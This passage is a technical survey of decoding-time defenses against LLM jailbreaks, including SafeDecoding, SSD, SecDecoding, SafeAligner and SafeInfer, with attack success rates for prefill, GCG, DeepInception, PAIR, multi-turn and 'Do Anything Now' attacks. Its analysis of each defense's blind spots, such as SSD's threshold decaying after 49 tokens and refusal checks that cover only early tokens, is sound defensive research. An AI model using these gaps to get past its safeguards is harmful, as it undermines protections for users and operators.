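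To see what happens when a reply doesn't open with a refusal, Qi and colleagues placed the first tokens of a harmful answer at the start of the reply and let the model continue. They then tried to extend the safety training past the opening tokens by fine-tuning the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came at the start of the reply. Otherwise it followed between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model learned to break off and refuse. Harmless requests with the model's original answers helped preserve its ordinary behavior.

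| Harmful tokens already in place | Original chat model: ASR | After recovery training: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Five tokens accounted for most of the attack's effect on the original model. The recovery training nearly eliminated that effect and also helped against other attacks, such as GCG, whose success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Scores on general tests changed little. The largest drop was on AlpacaEval, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

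Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo deeper training, and they expect that attackers may adapt. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, calls deep alignment necessary but not sufficient.

### Can SafeDecoding rescue a reply that has already gone wrong?

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) ran the same kind of test on SafeDecoding and also gave two of the target models recovery training. The table shows the attack success rate when the response already starts with 20 harmful tokens.

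| Target model | No defense | SafeDecoding | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 34.2% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | Not reported |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 26.7% |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference. For the smaller Llama model, the change was one request out of 330. The results with 10 and 40 tokens were similar, and the largest improvement was 3.6 points, for Vicuna with 10 tokens. Llama's undefended rate was lower than in Qi and colleagues' test, perhaps because a different model judged the answers.

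This failure follows from the design. If the two guided tokens count from the start of the reply, the harmful opening uses them up before the model writes anything. If they come right after the opening, they can help only if the expert would refuse mid-answer. The expert's training examples all begin with a refusal, so it was never trained to do that, and a longer window would not fix the gap in training. To recover from a harmful opening, a defense probably needs both an expert trained to recover and a window that extends past the opening.

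Operators can also block this attack by not letting users write the start of the assistant's reply. Anyone who runs an open model can get around that restriction, but they could also turn off SafeDecoding. The test is still informative for hosted models, because a disguised prompt can lead a model into the same kind of opening.

Recovery training itself had worse side effects in this replication than in Qi and colleagues' results. Vicuna's score on GSM8K, a math test, fell from 24.6% to 11.0%, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 15.9% to 11.6%. Llama also refused 29.6% of harmless prompts from XSTest, up from 20.0%, as classified by a judge model. The choice of harmless training examples may account for some of the difference between the two studies.

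### The windows compared

Two other defenses use short windows. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes decoding a single token meant to trigger the model's own refusal, and notes that MoGU, a defense from 2024, protects the first five tokens. Wang and colleagues' Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding uses a small expert throughout the reply and regularly checks how often the models agree. The table also includes the methods from before 2024 and proxy-tuning, which had other purposes.

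| Method | Tokens it changes | Can it act at token 30? |
|---|---|---|
| One safety trigger token | 1 | No |
| SafeDecoding | First 2 | No |
| MoGU | First 5 | No |
| DExperts, Contrastive Decoding, Instructive Decoding, proxy-tuning | Every token | Yes |
| ROSE, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding | Every token | Yes |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | Every token, with a strength that depends on agreement | Yes |
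| Gated methods of 2025 and 2026 | Only tokens that pass a test | If the test flags it |

Changing only the first few tokens saves computation and limits the harm that a poor expert can do to ordinary answers, but the defense cannot respond to anything that happens later. Acting on every token removes this limitation but requires computing a second set of predictions for the whole answer, even though most requests are harmless. It also helps only where the expert's predictions favor a safe continuation, and the divergence measurements suggest that ordinary safety training does little to produce such predictions in the middle of a harmful answer.

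A test for when to intervene could in principle avoid both drawbacks, but it would need a reliable warning sign early enough for the intervention to help.

### When the warning signs appear

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, looked for such a sign in the logits. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, does not change the reply. At each step it compares words typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", with words typical of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot":

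Sₜ = (mean compliance logit) − (mean refusal logit)

Each mean covers the ten highest logits among the tokens on that list. A positive margin favors compliance, and a negative one favors refusal.

The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They attacked each model with GCG, DeepInception and a multi-turn attack, which makes a harmful request seem normal over three turns of conversation before asking for it. They used 60 requests for each combination of model and attack, and a classifier judged 285 of the 720 replies harmful.

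The average margin over the first five tokens indicated whether an attack had succeeded about as well as the average over the whole reply. Given a random pair of one successful and one failed attack, the five-token average correctly distinguished them 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 76% for the whole reply, 72% for the first three tokens, and 68% for the margin before the first token. In failed attacks, the margin typically shifted toward refusal early. In one printed example on Mistral, it first favored refusal at token 5 in a failed attack, but only at token 42 in a successful attack with the same request.

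The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Under GCG, the five-token margin was right only 55% of the time for Qwen, which is close to guessing. It was right 96% of the time for Llama, but only five of the GCG attacks on Llama had succeeded.

Park and colleagues turned the finding into a rule that stops the reply and refuses if the margin favors refusal at none of the first five tokens. The counts below are calculated from their published rates, with 240 requests for each attack.

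| Attack | Harmful replies without the rule | Harmful replies with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 139 | 8 |
| GCG | 105 | 45 |
| Multi-turn | 41 | 41 |
| All | 285 (39.6%) | 94 (13.1%) |

The rule stopped none of the 41 harmful replies to multi-turn attacks, so the margin must have favored refusal at least once within the first five tokens of each, yet the model still gave a harmful answer. The same is true of all 94 replies that got past the rule, a third of the total. The margin can favor refusal without the model writing one, so these replies may not resemble Guanaco's reversal. But they show that early signs of refusal do not guarantee a safe answer, and a defense that only strengthens those signs might do less against such attacks than against DeepInception.

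Some of the rule's success also comes from detecting the format of an attack. It stopped no harmless requests in their ordinary form, but 46.0% of those the researchers had put into an attack's wrapper. A variant that also required a warning sign before the first token reduced this to 12.6%. For Qwen under GCG, the timing of the shift barely separated successes from failures, yet the rule still cut the attack's success rate from 76.7% to 8.3%. It must have stopped most of these replies regardless of how they would have ended.

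When the margin favors compliance, refusal tokens rank orders of magnitude lower in the model's predictions. Xu and colleagues saw refusals near the top of the list for the first token, but in the middle of a compliant answer there may be none ranked high enough to use. SafeDecoding can only choose tokens that rank high for both models, so extending its window to later tokens would often give it nothing useful to strengthen.

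A model's internal activity can still show that a reply is harmful after the opening tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The activity at these tokens differs more and more clearly between harmful and harmless replies as the reply gets longer. The activity at the reply's last ordinary token is a much weaker signal. A defense with access to this internal activity could check a long answer at intervals without running an expert at every step.

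### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often at length, before it answers the user, so its output has two openings. With m = 2 and no other change, SafeDecoding would guide only the first two tokens of the reasoning, which may be as neutral as "Okay, so". The first words of the answer, where a refusal would normally appear, would come much later and be unguided. Guiding those words instead would leave the reasoning unprotected, and it might already contain harmful content that the answer could use.

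*ReasoningGuard* (2025) tested SafeDecoding on two such models, versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. One test used unsafe prompts from XSTest and scored the reasoning and the final answer separately. With SafeDecoding, the share of final answers that fully complied rose from 42% to 48% on one model and fell from 54% to 50% on the other. For the reasoning, the share fell from 32% to 28% and from 26% to 24%. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts, so each difference would be one to three prompts.

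The test could detect a stronger defense. RealSafe-R1, a version of these models with additional safety training, fully complied with none of the unsafe prompts in its final answers. It also refused 40% and 24% of the safe prompts outright, whereas SafeDecoding refused none. SafeDecoding had almost no effect in either direction, which would be expected if the two tokens it changed fell on a neutral opening. A weak expert could also produce this result, and the scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. The prompts contained no jailbreaks, so the results provide little evidence about disguised attacks.

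Reasoning length also affects safety. *SafeChain* (2025) found that skipping, shortening or extending the reasoning of R1 models each made them safer than usual, so a defense cannot assume that longer reasoning is more dangerous.

SafePath trains a model to begin its reasoning on harmful requests with a short phrase about safety. In a comparison in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), it reduced the attack success rate of a 7-billion-parameter R1 model from 66.0% to 25.6% on StrongReject and from 64.4% to 32.8% on WildJailbreak, two collections of harmful prompts. Math scores hardly changed. Opening tokens can therefore still influence a reasoning model, at least when it has been trained to use them for a clear purpose.

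*ShallowDefend* (2026), a defense against multi-turn attacks, trains the model to write an assessment of the request and an explicit decision before responding. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. The paper concludes that this removes the single weak point of a refusal prefix. The measurement supports only the claim that training moved its main effect to the decision, since divergence doesn't show whether an attacker could manipulate the assessment. With this format, a decoding defense could intervene at the decision itself, however many tokens of reasoning came before it.

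## Small experts for large models, 2024 to 2025

Fine-tuning a copy of the target takes less than a minute at 7 billion parameters, but larger targets need more computation and memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fills about 140 GB of memory, and a fully fine-tuned copy needs another 140 GB. A LoRA expert avoids most of that extra memory, but it still requires fine-tuning the large model and running a second pass through it for every guided token.

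An expert with 1 billion parameters adds only about 2 GB of memory, but it knows less and reasons less well than the target model, so mixing in its predictions can make ordinary answers worse. In four methods from 2024 and 2025, researchers moved toward smaller experts and tried to use their refusals without introducing their mistakes.

### SafeAligner and SafeInfer

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAligner*, used two helpers with opposite training. Both learned from the same 628 harmful requests. The "sentinel" saw safe answers from GPT-4, and the "intruder" saw harmful answers from a Llama 3 model whose safety training the researchers had undone. At each step the method gives every token the value

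(1 − α)·p + α(p_S − p_I)

where p is the target's probability, p_S the sentinel's and p_I the intruder's. This is the contrast from DExperts with probabilities in place of logits. When the two helpers agree, as they should on a harmless request, only (1 − α)·p is left, and the tokens keep their order.

The paper then applies softmax to these values so that the method also works with sampling. Applied as written, this would ruin the sampled text because the values lie between −1 and 1. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a token with the maximum score would have a probability of only about 0.003%. The experiments avoided this problem by using greedy decoding.

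GPT-4 rated the replies to five kinds of jailbreak from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). The defense raised the average score from 1.83 to 4.24 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, from 3.15 to 4.82 for Microsoft's Phi-3-small and from 4.37 to 4.92 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In these tests the helpers were as large as the target. Huang and colleagues also used two Qwen1.5 helpers of 0.5 billion parameters each to steer Qwen1.5 targets of up to 7 billion parameters, and the safety score rose by more than 25% at every target size. A higher α made replies safer but less useful, and the researchers recommend values between 0.4 and 0.6.

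The sentinel was a poor assistant by itself. It scored 30% to 46% lower on MT-Bench than the untuned models, a loss similar to the one Xu and colleagues saw in their own expert.

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, subtract a harmful model and do without a safe one. They first change the target's internal activity. They run it on about 100 prompts that contain examples of harmful questions with safe answers, average the activity of selected components, and add the resulting vector, at half strength, to one of the target's layers. Then they adjust the predictions:

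p′ − λ·C, where C = softmax(max(log p′, log p_h))

Here p′ is the probability from the modified target and p_h the probability from a copy fine-tuned on about 100 harmful answers. For each token, C takes the larger of the two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weight λ is 0.99. Suppose p′ is 0.6 for "Sure", 0.3 for "Sorry" and 0.1 for everything else, while p_h is 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08. The larger values are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. Subtracting 0.99 times these values from p′ leaves −0.09 for "Sure" and 0.07 for "Sorry", so the reply opens with a refusal. If the two models agree completely, each token keeps 1% of its probability and the tokens' ranking stays the same.

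On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the defense reduced the success rate of undisguised AdvBench requests from 20.0% to 2.7%, and of HEx-PHI requests from 49.1% to 3.6%. Most of the reduction came from the subtraction, since the rates were 1.9% and 5.5% without the added vector. On Mistral-7B, 21.5% of AdvBench requests and 34.6% of HEx-PHI requests still succeeded against the full method. Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 17.8% to 20.1% for Llama and did not change for Mistral.

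SafeInfer does not save memory, because the harmful copy is the same size as the target. The harmful answers come from HarmEval, a question set that Banerjee and colleagues made and also used as a test, so the low rate of 1.1% on that test is weak evidence.

### A small model drafts, and the large one checks

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), which Wang and colleagues released in August 2025, also uses the small expert to speed up the large model. It does this with speculative sampling, an older technique unrelated to safety.

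A large model normally needs one full pass to generate each new token, but it can process several existing tokens in one pass, as it does with a prompt. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model processes them all in one pass, computing its own prediction at each position. With greedy decoding, the large model accepts the draft tokens until one differs from its own choice. It replaces that token with its own and discards the remaining drafts, and the small model starts again from there. The resulting text is the same as the large model would have generated alone.

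The speedup depends on how often the drafts match. SSD drafts three tokens per round. If each has an 80% chance of matching, one pass of the large model yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 tokens on average. If a pass of the small model takes a tenth as long, the round takes as long as 1.3 passes of the large model, or 0.53 passes per token. At a 50% chance of matching, it takes 0.74 passes per token.

At each position, SSD mixes the predictions of the target and the expert, and it accepts a draft token only if this mixture, rather than the target alone, would have chosen it. The reply is therefore no longer the one the target would have written.

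### Why a single mixing weight fails

Wang and colleagues wanted the protection to last beyond the opening of an answer. They gave TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, the recovery training that teaches a model to break off a harmful answer. They then used it in SafeDecoding's formula as the expert for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They tested the combination on GSM8K math problems and on harmful requests whose answers already began with 20 harmful tokens.

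No value of α worked for both tests. A high α severely reduced the math score, while at a low α the target kept writing the harmful answer. The paper plots this as a curve but gives no numbers.

| Situation | Token | Target | Small expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math answer | 42 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Math answer | 24 (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Harmful answer under way | Then | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Harmful answer under way | I (as in "I cannot") | 0.02 | 0.70 |

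The formula p + α(p⁺ − p) switches from the target's choice to the expert's at α = g / (g − g⁺), where g and g⁺ are how much more probability the target and the expert, respectively, give the target's choice than the expert's. The switch happens at 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55 in the math answer and at 0.88 / 1.48 ≈ 0.59 in the harmful answer. No single α gives both the right number and the refusal, because the right number requires an α below 0.55 and the refusal requires one above 0.59.

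SafeDecoding largely avoids this conflict because its expert is as capable as the target and guides only two tokens. A small expert that guides the whole answer can affect every step of a calculation. The candidate set may also exclude a correct number if TinyLlama ranks it low.

### The match ratio

SSD solves the problem by using different settings for different requests, and it takes the warning sign from the drafting itself. On a harmless request, the expert and the mixture usually choose the same token. On a harmful one, the expert drafts a refusal while the target continues to comply, and many drafts fail. SSD divides the reply into bins of seven tokens and computes for each bin

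match ratio = (tokens that the expert drafted and the mixture accepted) / 7

In the tests with TinyLlama and Llama-2-13B, the average ratio was clearly higher for math problems than for harmful requests, especially early in the reply. The ratio requires no extra computation because speculative sampling already produces the matches.

The ratio decides between two modes:

- **Intersection**, for requests that seem harmless. The candidates are the tokens that both models rank highly, as in SafeDecoding, with a set size of 10. If this set contains none of the target's few favorite tokens, SSD uses the target's own top 10 instead, which protects answers that the expert doesn't understand. The mixing weight is low, at 0.3 for the Llama 2 models.
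- **Union**, for requests that seem harmful. The candidates are the top 10 tokens of either model, so a refusal token is available even if the target ranks it very low. The weight rises to 0.8.

Every reply starts in Intersection. In this example, a jailbreak has made the target begin an answer about burglary, and the next seven tokens are as follows.

| Position | Expert's draft | Token chosen | Match |
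|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | First | No |
| 2 | , | , | Yes |
| 3 | I | look | No |
| 4 | for | for | Yes |
| 5 | help | a | No |
| 6 | way | door | No |
| 7 | . | . | Yes |

Three of the seven drafts match, so the ratio is 0.43. The initial threshold is 0.6, which requires at least five matches, and SSD switches to Union. For the eighth token, let the target give "Then" a probability of 0.85 and "I" only 0.001, outside its top 10, while the expert gives them 0.05 and 0.70. In Intersection, "I" would not be a candidate. In Union it is, and at a weight of 0.8 the values are

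- "Then": 0.85 + 0.8(0.05 − 0.85) = 0.21
- "I": 0.001 + 0.8(0.70 − 0.001) = 0.56

The reply now turns into a refusal. The refusal required both changes, because at the old weight of 0.3, "Then" would have scored 0.61 and "I" 0.21, even with "I" on the list.

The target has already written seven tokens of harmful advice by then, which is why the expert needs recovery training.

The two models tend to agree more as a reply gets longer, so SSD relaxes the test over time. Whenever a check leaves the mode unchanged, the threshold falls by 0.1, and when the mode changes, it returns to 0.6. The weight in Intersection also falls by 0.15 per unchanged check, but never below 0.3. Since the Llama 2 models start at 0.3, this second rule does nothing for them. It matters only for Vicuna, which starts at 0.45. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the comparison backward, with a low ratio leading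 to Intersection. The main text and its illustration make clear that a low ratio should lead to Union.)

Under these rules, if a reply stays in Intersection, the threshold reaches zero at the seventh check, after 49 tokens, and SSD can hardly switch to Union from then on. A reply that turns harmful after a harmless paragraph would therefore face only Intersection, the weak setting, a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss.

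A period in Union is also likely to be short. At a weight of 0.8, the mixture mostly follows the expert, so the expert's drafts are accepted and the ratio rises, regardless of the target's own predictions. This does no harm if the reply has turned into a refusal within seven tokens, because the target will probably continue the refusal. Otherwise, the defense may relax too early.

### How well SSD worked

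The main test again used harmful requests with part of a harmful answer already written. The table gives the attack success rate without a defense and with SSD. The expert was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for Llama 3.1 and TinyLlama for the other models.

| Target model | 10 harmful tokens | 20 harmful tokens | 40 harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 33.0% → 3.6% | 34.2% → 5.8% | 34.5% → 9.7% |
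| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 25.2% → 3.3% | 32.4% → 5.5% | 27.9% → 8.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.2% → 10.9% | 68.8% → 10.3% | 65.8% → 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.7% → 2.5% | 49.8% → 5.9% | 50.2% → 4.7% |

A model with 1.1 billion parameters thus transferred most of its ability to recover to a model 12 times its size. SSD protected Vicuna better than recovery training of Vicuna itself, which left 20% to 27% of attacks successful. Vicuna needed stronger settings, with a weight of 2 in Union.

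The results against ordinary jailbreaks were less even. The Llama 2 models resisted most of these attacks without a defense. On Vicuna, SSD cut the success rate of GCG from 86% to 10%, of DeepInception from 58% to 8% and of PAIR from 80% to 18%. Direct recovery training did better, with rates of 0% to 2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that SSD did worse because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style, though they did not test this. The explanation is plausible, since a difference in style also lowers the match ratio on harmless requests, which makes the ratio a poorer sign of danger.

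| Target model | GSM8K score | Helpfulness (1–5) | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 15.9% → 13.7% | 4.15 → 4.08 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 32.3% → 26.5% | 4.40 → 4.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.6% → 22.4% | 4.12 → 3.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.8% → 75.2% | 4.23 → 3.93 | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues describe usefulness as largely intact. That is fair for the everyday questions behind the helpfulness rating, at least on the three older models, but generous for math, where the 13-billion-parameter model lost 18% of its score. Switching between modes reduced the damage from a small expert but did not eliminate it. Training the model itself can do far more damage, as when recovery training cut Llama 3.1's math score from 81.8% to 10.3%.

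SSD caused little additional over-refusal on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The rate of wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 20.0% to 20.8% as measured by a judge model, and from 26.8% to 30.4% as measured by phrase matching. The researchers did not run this test on the other models.

The last column gives the time per token relative to the undefended model, and it shows that SSD made all three models faster. The comparison favors SSD, though, because an operator could probably gain at least as much speed by using an untuned TinyLlama for plain speculative sampling, with no defense. The paper doesn't report that baseline, so how much the defense itself slows generation is unknown.

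Changing the weights on the smaller Llama 2 had modest effects. With 20 harmful tokens in place, raising the Intersection weight from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the attack success rate from 5.5% to 8.2%, even though it gave the safety expert more influence. Wang and colleagues explain that a higher weight also raises the match ratio on some harmful requests, so SSD switches to Union less often. Because SSD relies on the expert both to detect an attack and to respond to it, an attack that works on both the expert and the target would keep the ratio high and avoid the switch. They did not test attacks designed to do this.

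### SecDecoding: subtracting the small model's own habits

SSD uses TinyLlama's full predictions, so TinyLlama's poor arithmetic also affects the mixture. If a second small model made the same arithmetic mistakes but lacked the safety training, subtracting its predictions would cancel the mistakes and leave mainly the effect of the training. This method is called proxy-tuning, and *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to jailbreaks with a weight that changes from token to token.

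Two preliminary experiments shaped the method. One used 100 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and forced each reply to begin with a given word. Starting with "I" lowered the jailbreaks' success rate from 85% to 46% on Qwen2-7B, but only from 85% to 70% on Vicuna. Starting with "I'm" lowered it to 19% on Qwen2-7B and 38% on Vicuna. Even a single ambiguous token helps, though much less reliably than a full refusal phrase.

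The other experiment compared models before and after safety fine-tuning. Even in replies that were still harmful after the training, refusal tokens had become more likely. An expert that fails to refuse can therefore still provide a usable signal through the change in its token probabilities from fine-tuning, as the hesitant expert does in SafeDecoding.

Wang, Liu and colleagues made the small expert by fine-tuning a small model on 18 harmless questions and the 36 harmful requests from SafeDecoding. A larger model of the same family wrote the refusals, because the small one might not refuse reliably. The small model answered the harmless questions itself, so that training would change its ordinary answers as little as possible.

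At token t, the method computes

z + αₜ(z⁺ − z⁻)

where z stands for the target's logits, z⁺ for those of the small expert and z⁻ for those of its untuned twin. The weight is

αₜ = 10 · (1 − exp(−10·dₜ)) · exp(−0.05·(t − 1))

dₜ measures how much the twins' probabilities differ on a fixed list of words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "sure". It is the sum of the absolute differences, leaving out tokens that both twins rate as very unlikely. The paper calls this a Wasserstein distance, but the formula is a plain sum of differences. The last factor halves the strength of the intervention about every 14 tokens of the reply.

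| Disagreement dₜ | α at token 1 | α at token 15 | α at token 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.86 |

If the expert gives "I" a probability of 0.60 and "Sure" 0.20, while the twin gives them 0.20 and 0.70, then d is 0.9 and α is almost exactly 10. Because adding logits multiplies probabilities, "I" gains a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and "Sure" shrinks by a factor of about 275,000. The target would now refuse even if it had originally given "Sure" a billion times the probability of "I". SafeDecoding could not do this because its candidate set would exclude a token that unlikely.

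On a harmless request the effect is weaker because the twins' probabilities are closer together and α is smaller. If the twins give "I" probabilities of 0.11 and 0.10, and "Sure" 0.60 and 0.61, then d is 0.02 and α is 1.8. Raising the ratio for "I", 1.1, to the power of 1.8 increases the word's weight by only 19%.

The formula has no candidate set or plausibility rule to limit the effect of such large exponents. When the twins disagree about refusal words, it also raises random differences between them on rare tokens to the tenth power. The high weight is probably safe only because refusal tokens usually gain more than the rare tokens do.

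SecDecoding stops permanently once α falls below one millionth, which would take more than 300 tokens through fading alone. But if neither twin gives any word on the list a noticeable probability at some step, d is zero and the rule, read literally, ends the defense at once. This is less likely because the list contains common words such as "with" and "can", as well as the comma, but it could still happen.

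### How well SecDecoding worked

The tests used the ordinary Qwen2-7B and three uncensored models, whose makers had removed most of the safety training. A pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models guided Qwen2-7B. Wang, Liu and colleagues chose uncensored Llama models because the attacks rarely worked on the ordinary ones. The table gives attack success rates without a defense and with SecDecoding, including the average over seven attacks.

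| Target model | GCG | DeepInception | PAIR | Seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 82% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 68% → 1% |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 60% → 6% | 100% → 28% | 76% → 0% | 88% → 8% |
| Llama 3, 8B, uncensored | 84% → 2% | 98% → 0% | 56% → 8% | 63% → 3% |
| Llama 3, 70B, uncensored | 96% → 6% | 78% → 2% | 90% → 20% | 90% → 12% |

Two models with 1 billion parameters each steered a model with 70 billion, which almost never refused requests on its own and so had few refusals to strengthen. SafeDecoding had been weakest on uncensored models, and most attacks on Dolphin still succeeded in its tests.

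The paper's claim that SecDecoding cuts the success rate of a wide range of attacks to near zero is too strong. In an appendix test of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules, SecDecoding lowered the success rate from 85–97% to 28–44%, depending on the model. People write these prompts by hand and share them freely, so such attacks are not unusual.

The scoring is also weak. Wang, Liu and colleagues searched for refusal phrases in replies of at most 32 tokens, so a reply that starts with a refusal but later answers the request would count as safe. A defense whose weight fades with each token might well allow such reversals. The seven-attack averages therefore show only that SecDecoding produces refusals at the start of a reply.

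| Model | Helpfulness (1–5) | Depth (1–5) | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 4.38 → 4.27 | 3.86 → 3.79 | 64.0% → 64.3% | 57.5% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.65 → 4.58 | 4.07 → 4.03 | 80.2% → 79.9% | 77.2% → 74.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 4.37 → 4.07 | 3.92 → 3.50 | 64.3% → 63.6% | 51.9% → 43.2% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 4.69 → 4.30 | 4.45 → 3.77 | 81.1% → 79.6% | 66.2% → 54.4% |

The Qwen models kept nearly all their quality. The Llama models lost 9 to 12 points on TruthfulQA, and their answers became noticeably shallower. The researchers read each MMLU answer from the first output token, so the reassuring scores cover only one guided token and are weak evidence about longer answers. They did not use GSM8K, which would have shown whether the twins' arithmetic mistakes cancel out, and they report no test of over-refusal.

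Running three models slowed generation to 68% of the normal speed on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and 32% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Using the small expert as the drafting model for speculative sampling raised the speeds to 151% and 100%. As with SSD, the baseline is an undefended model without speculative sampling. The paper calls the acceleration lossless, but the printed algorithm for the fast version adds differences between probabilities, while the main formula adds differences between logits. The two methods can choose different tokens, so the safety results may not carry over exactly to the fast version.

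### What an operator needs

| Method | Extra models in the tests | Training data | Further access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAligner | Two, from 0.5B parameters each | 628 harmful requests, with safe and harmful answers | None |
| SafeInfer | One, as large as the target | About 100 harmful answers, and prompts with safe examples | The target's internal activity |
| SSD | One, 1B to 1.1B | Recovery examples and harmless requests | None |
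| SecDecoding | Two, 1B to 1.5B each | 36 refusals and 18 harmless answers | None |

SecDecoding needs the least data, and SSD adds the fewest parameters. SecDecoding's expert learned only to refuse at the start of a response, whereas SSD's learned to stop partway through. An operator could also train SecDecoding's expert to stop partway through, but its weight in the mix fades as the response goes on, so it would have little effect late in the response.

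All four methods combine predictions token by token, so in their basic form the models must share a vocabulary. An operator therefore depends on someone having released a small model with the same vocabulary as the large one. Such models exist for the Llama and Qwen families, and TinyLlama fits Vicuna because both use Llama 2's vocabulary. To get around the restriction, Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried turning each of the small model's tokens into text, dividing that text into the target model's tokens and spreading the probability over them. When a Llama pair guided the two Qwen models, success rates stayed at or below 4% for five attacks and reached 6% to 14% for the other two. The researchers note that the method can backfire when the two families prefer different refusal phrases, because each phrase may then lose probability.

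All four also need the target's probabilities at every step. Operators have these for open models but often not for models behind a company's interface. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that SecDecoding protected OpenAI's GPT-3.5 using only the five most likely tokens that its interface reveals. But the reported success rates of all five attacks are identical for GPT-3.5 and Qwen2-7B, both without a defense and with SecDecoding. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to produce the same numbers, so the table appears to contain a copying error and cannot support the claim.

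## Deciding when to intervene, and mixing models with different vocabularies, 2025 to 2026

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) checks for danger only once every seven tokens, using only the match ratio. Later methods check the request before the reply begins, the two models' predictions for every token, or a picture the user has attached. Any such check can miss an attack or raise a false alarm on a harmless request, and the consequences of an error depend on what the method does next. ALIGNBEAM, from June 2026, lets the expert and the target use different vocabularies but has no such check.

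### A running total of disagreement

*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding, which uses the same small experts as SSD, with the same recovery training. The method makes one decision before the reply begins and another at each token.

The first decision sets the mixing weight. In a step called self-reflection, the target model rates the request from 0 to 10 on four scales: severity (how dangerous the activity is), actionability (how far the request seeks usable instructions), evasion (signs of an attempt to get around safety rules) and targeting (how specific it is about real victims or places). If S is severity and P₁ and P₂ are the two highest of the other three scores, the overall risk is

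r = max(S, S/2 + (P₁ + P₂)/4)

α is 0.9 for the whole reply if r is above 5, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose the target rates a burglary request wrapped in a story at 4 for severity, 9 for actionability, 8 for evasion and 2 for targeting. Then r is 2 + 17/4 = 6.25, so α is 0.9. If the target rates severity at zero, r cannot exceed 5, so α is 0.1.

The second decision depends on how much the two models disagree about the next token:

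Iₜ = ½‖p_b − p_e‖₁ = ½ Σᵢ |p_b(i) − p_e(i)|

p_b stands for the target's probabilities and p_e for the expert's. Suppose the only tokens are "Sure", "Sorry" and "Hello". If the target gives them probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the expert (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the differences are 0.7, 0.7 and 0, and half their sum is 0.7. This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set of predictions into the other. It is 0 when the models agree completely and 1 when they have no likely tokens in common.

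The method adds these signals to a running total that leaks over time:

vₜ = (1 − 1/τ)·vₜ₋₁ + Iₜ

When the total reaches a threshold, the gate opens for one token and the total resets. While the gate is closed, the system uses the target's most likely token. The "single neuron" in the paper's title refers to this gating mechanism, not to a neuron inside the language model. The name comes from biological neurons, which also build up charge, fire and reset.

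The signal of 0.7 opens the gate at the first token if the threshold is 0.5, but at a threshold of 1.0 the gate stays closed and the target writes "Sure". If τ is 2, half of the total carries over to the next token, so a second signal of 0.7 brings the total to 1.05 and opens the gate. A steady signal of 0.4 would never open the gate, because the total would only approach 0.8.

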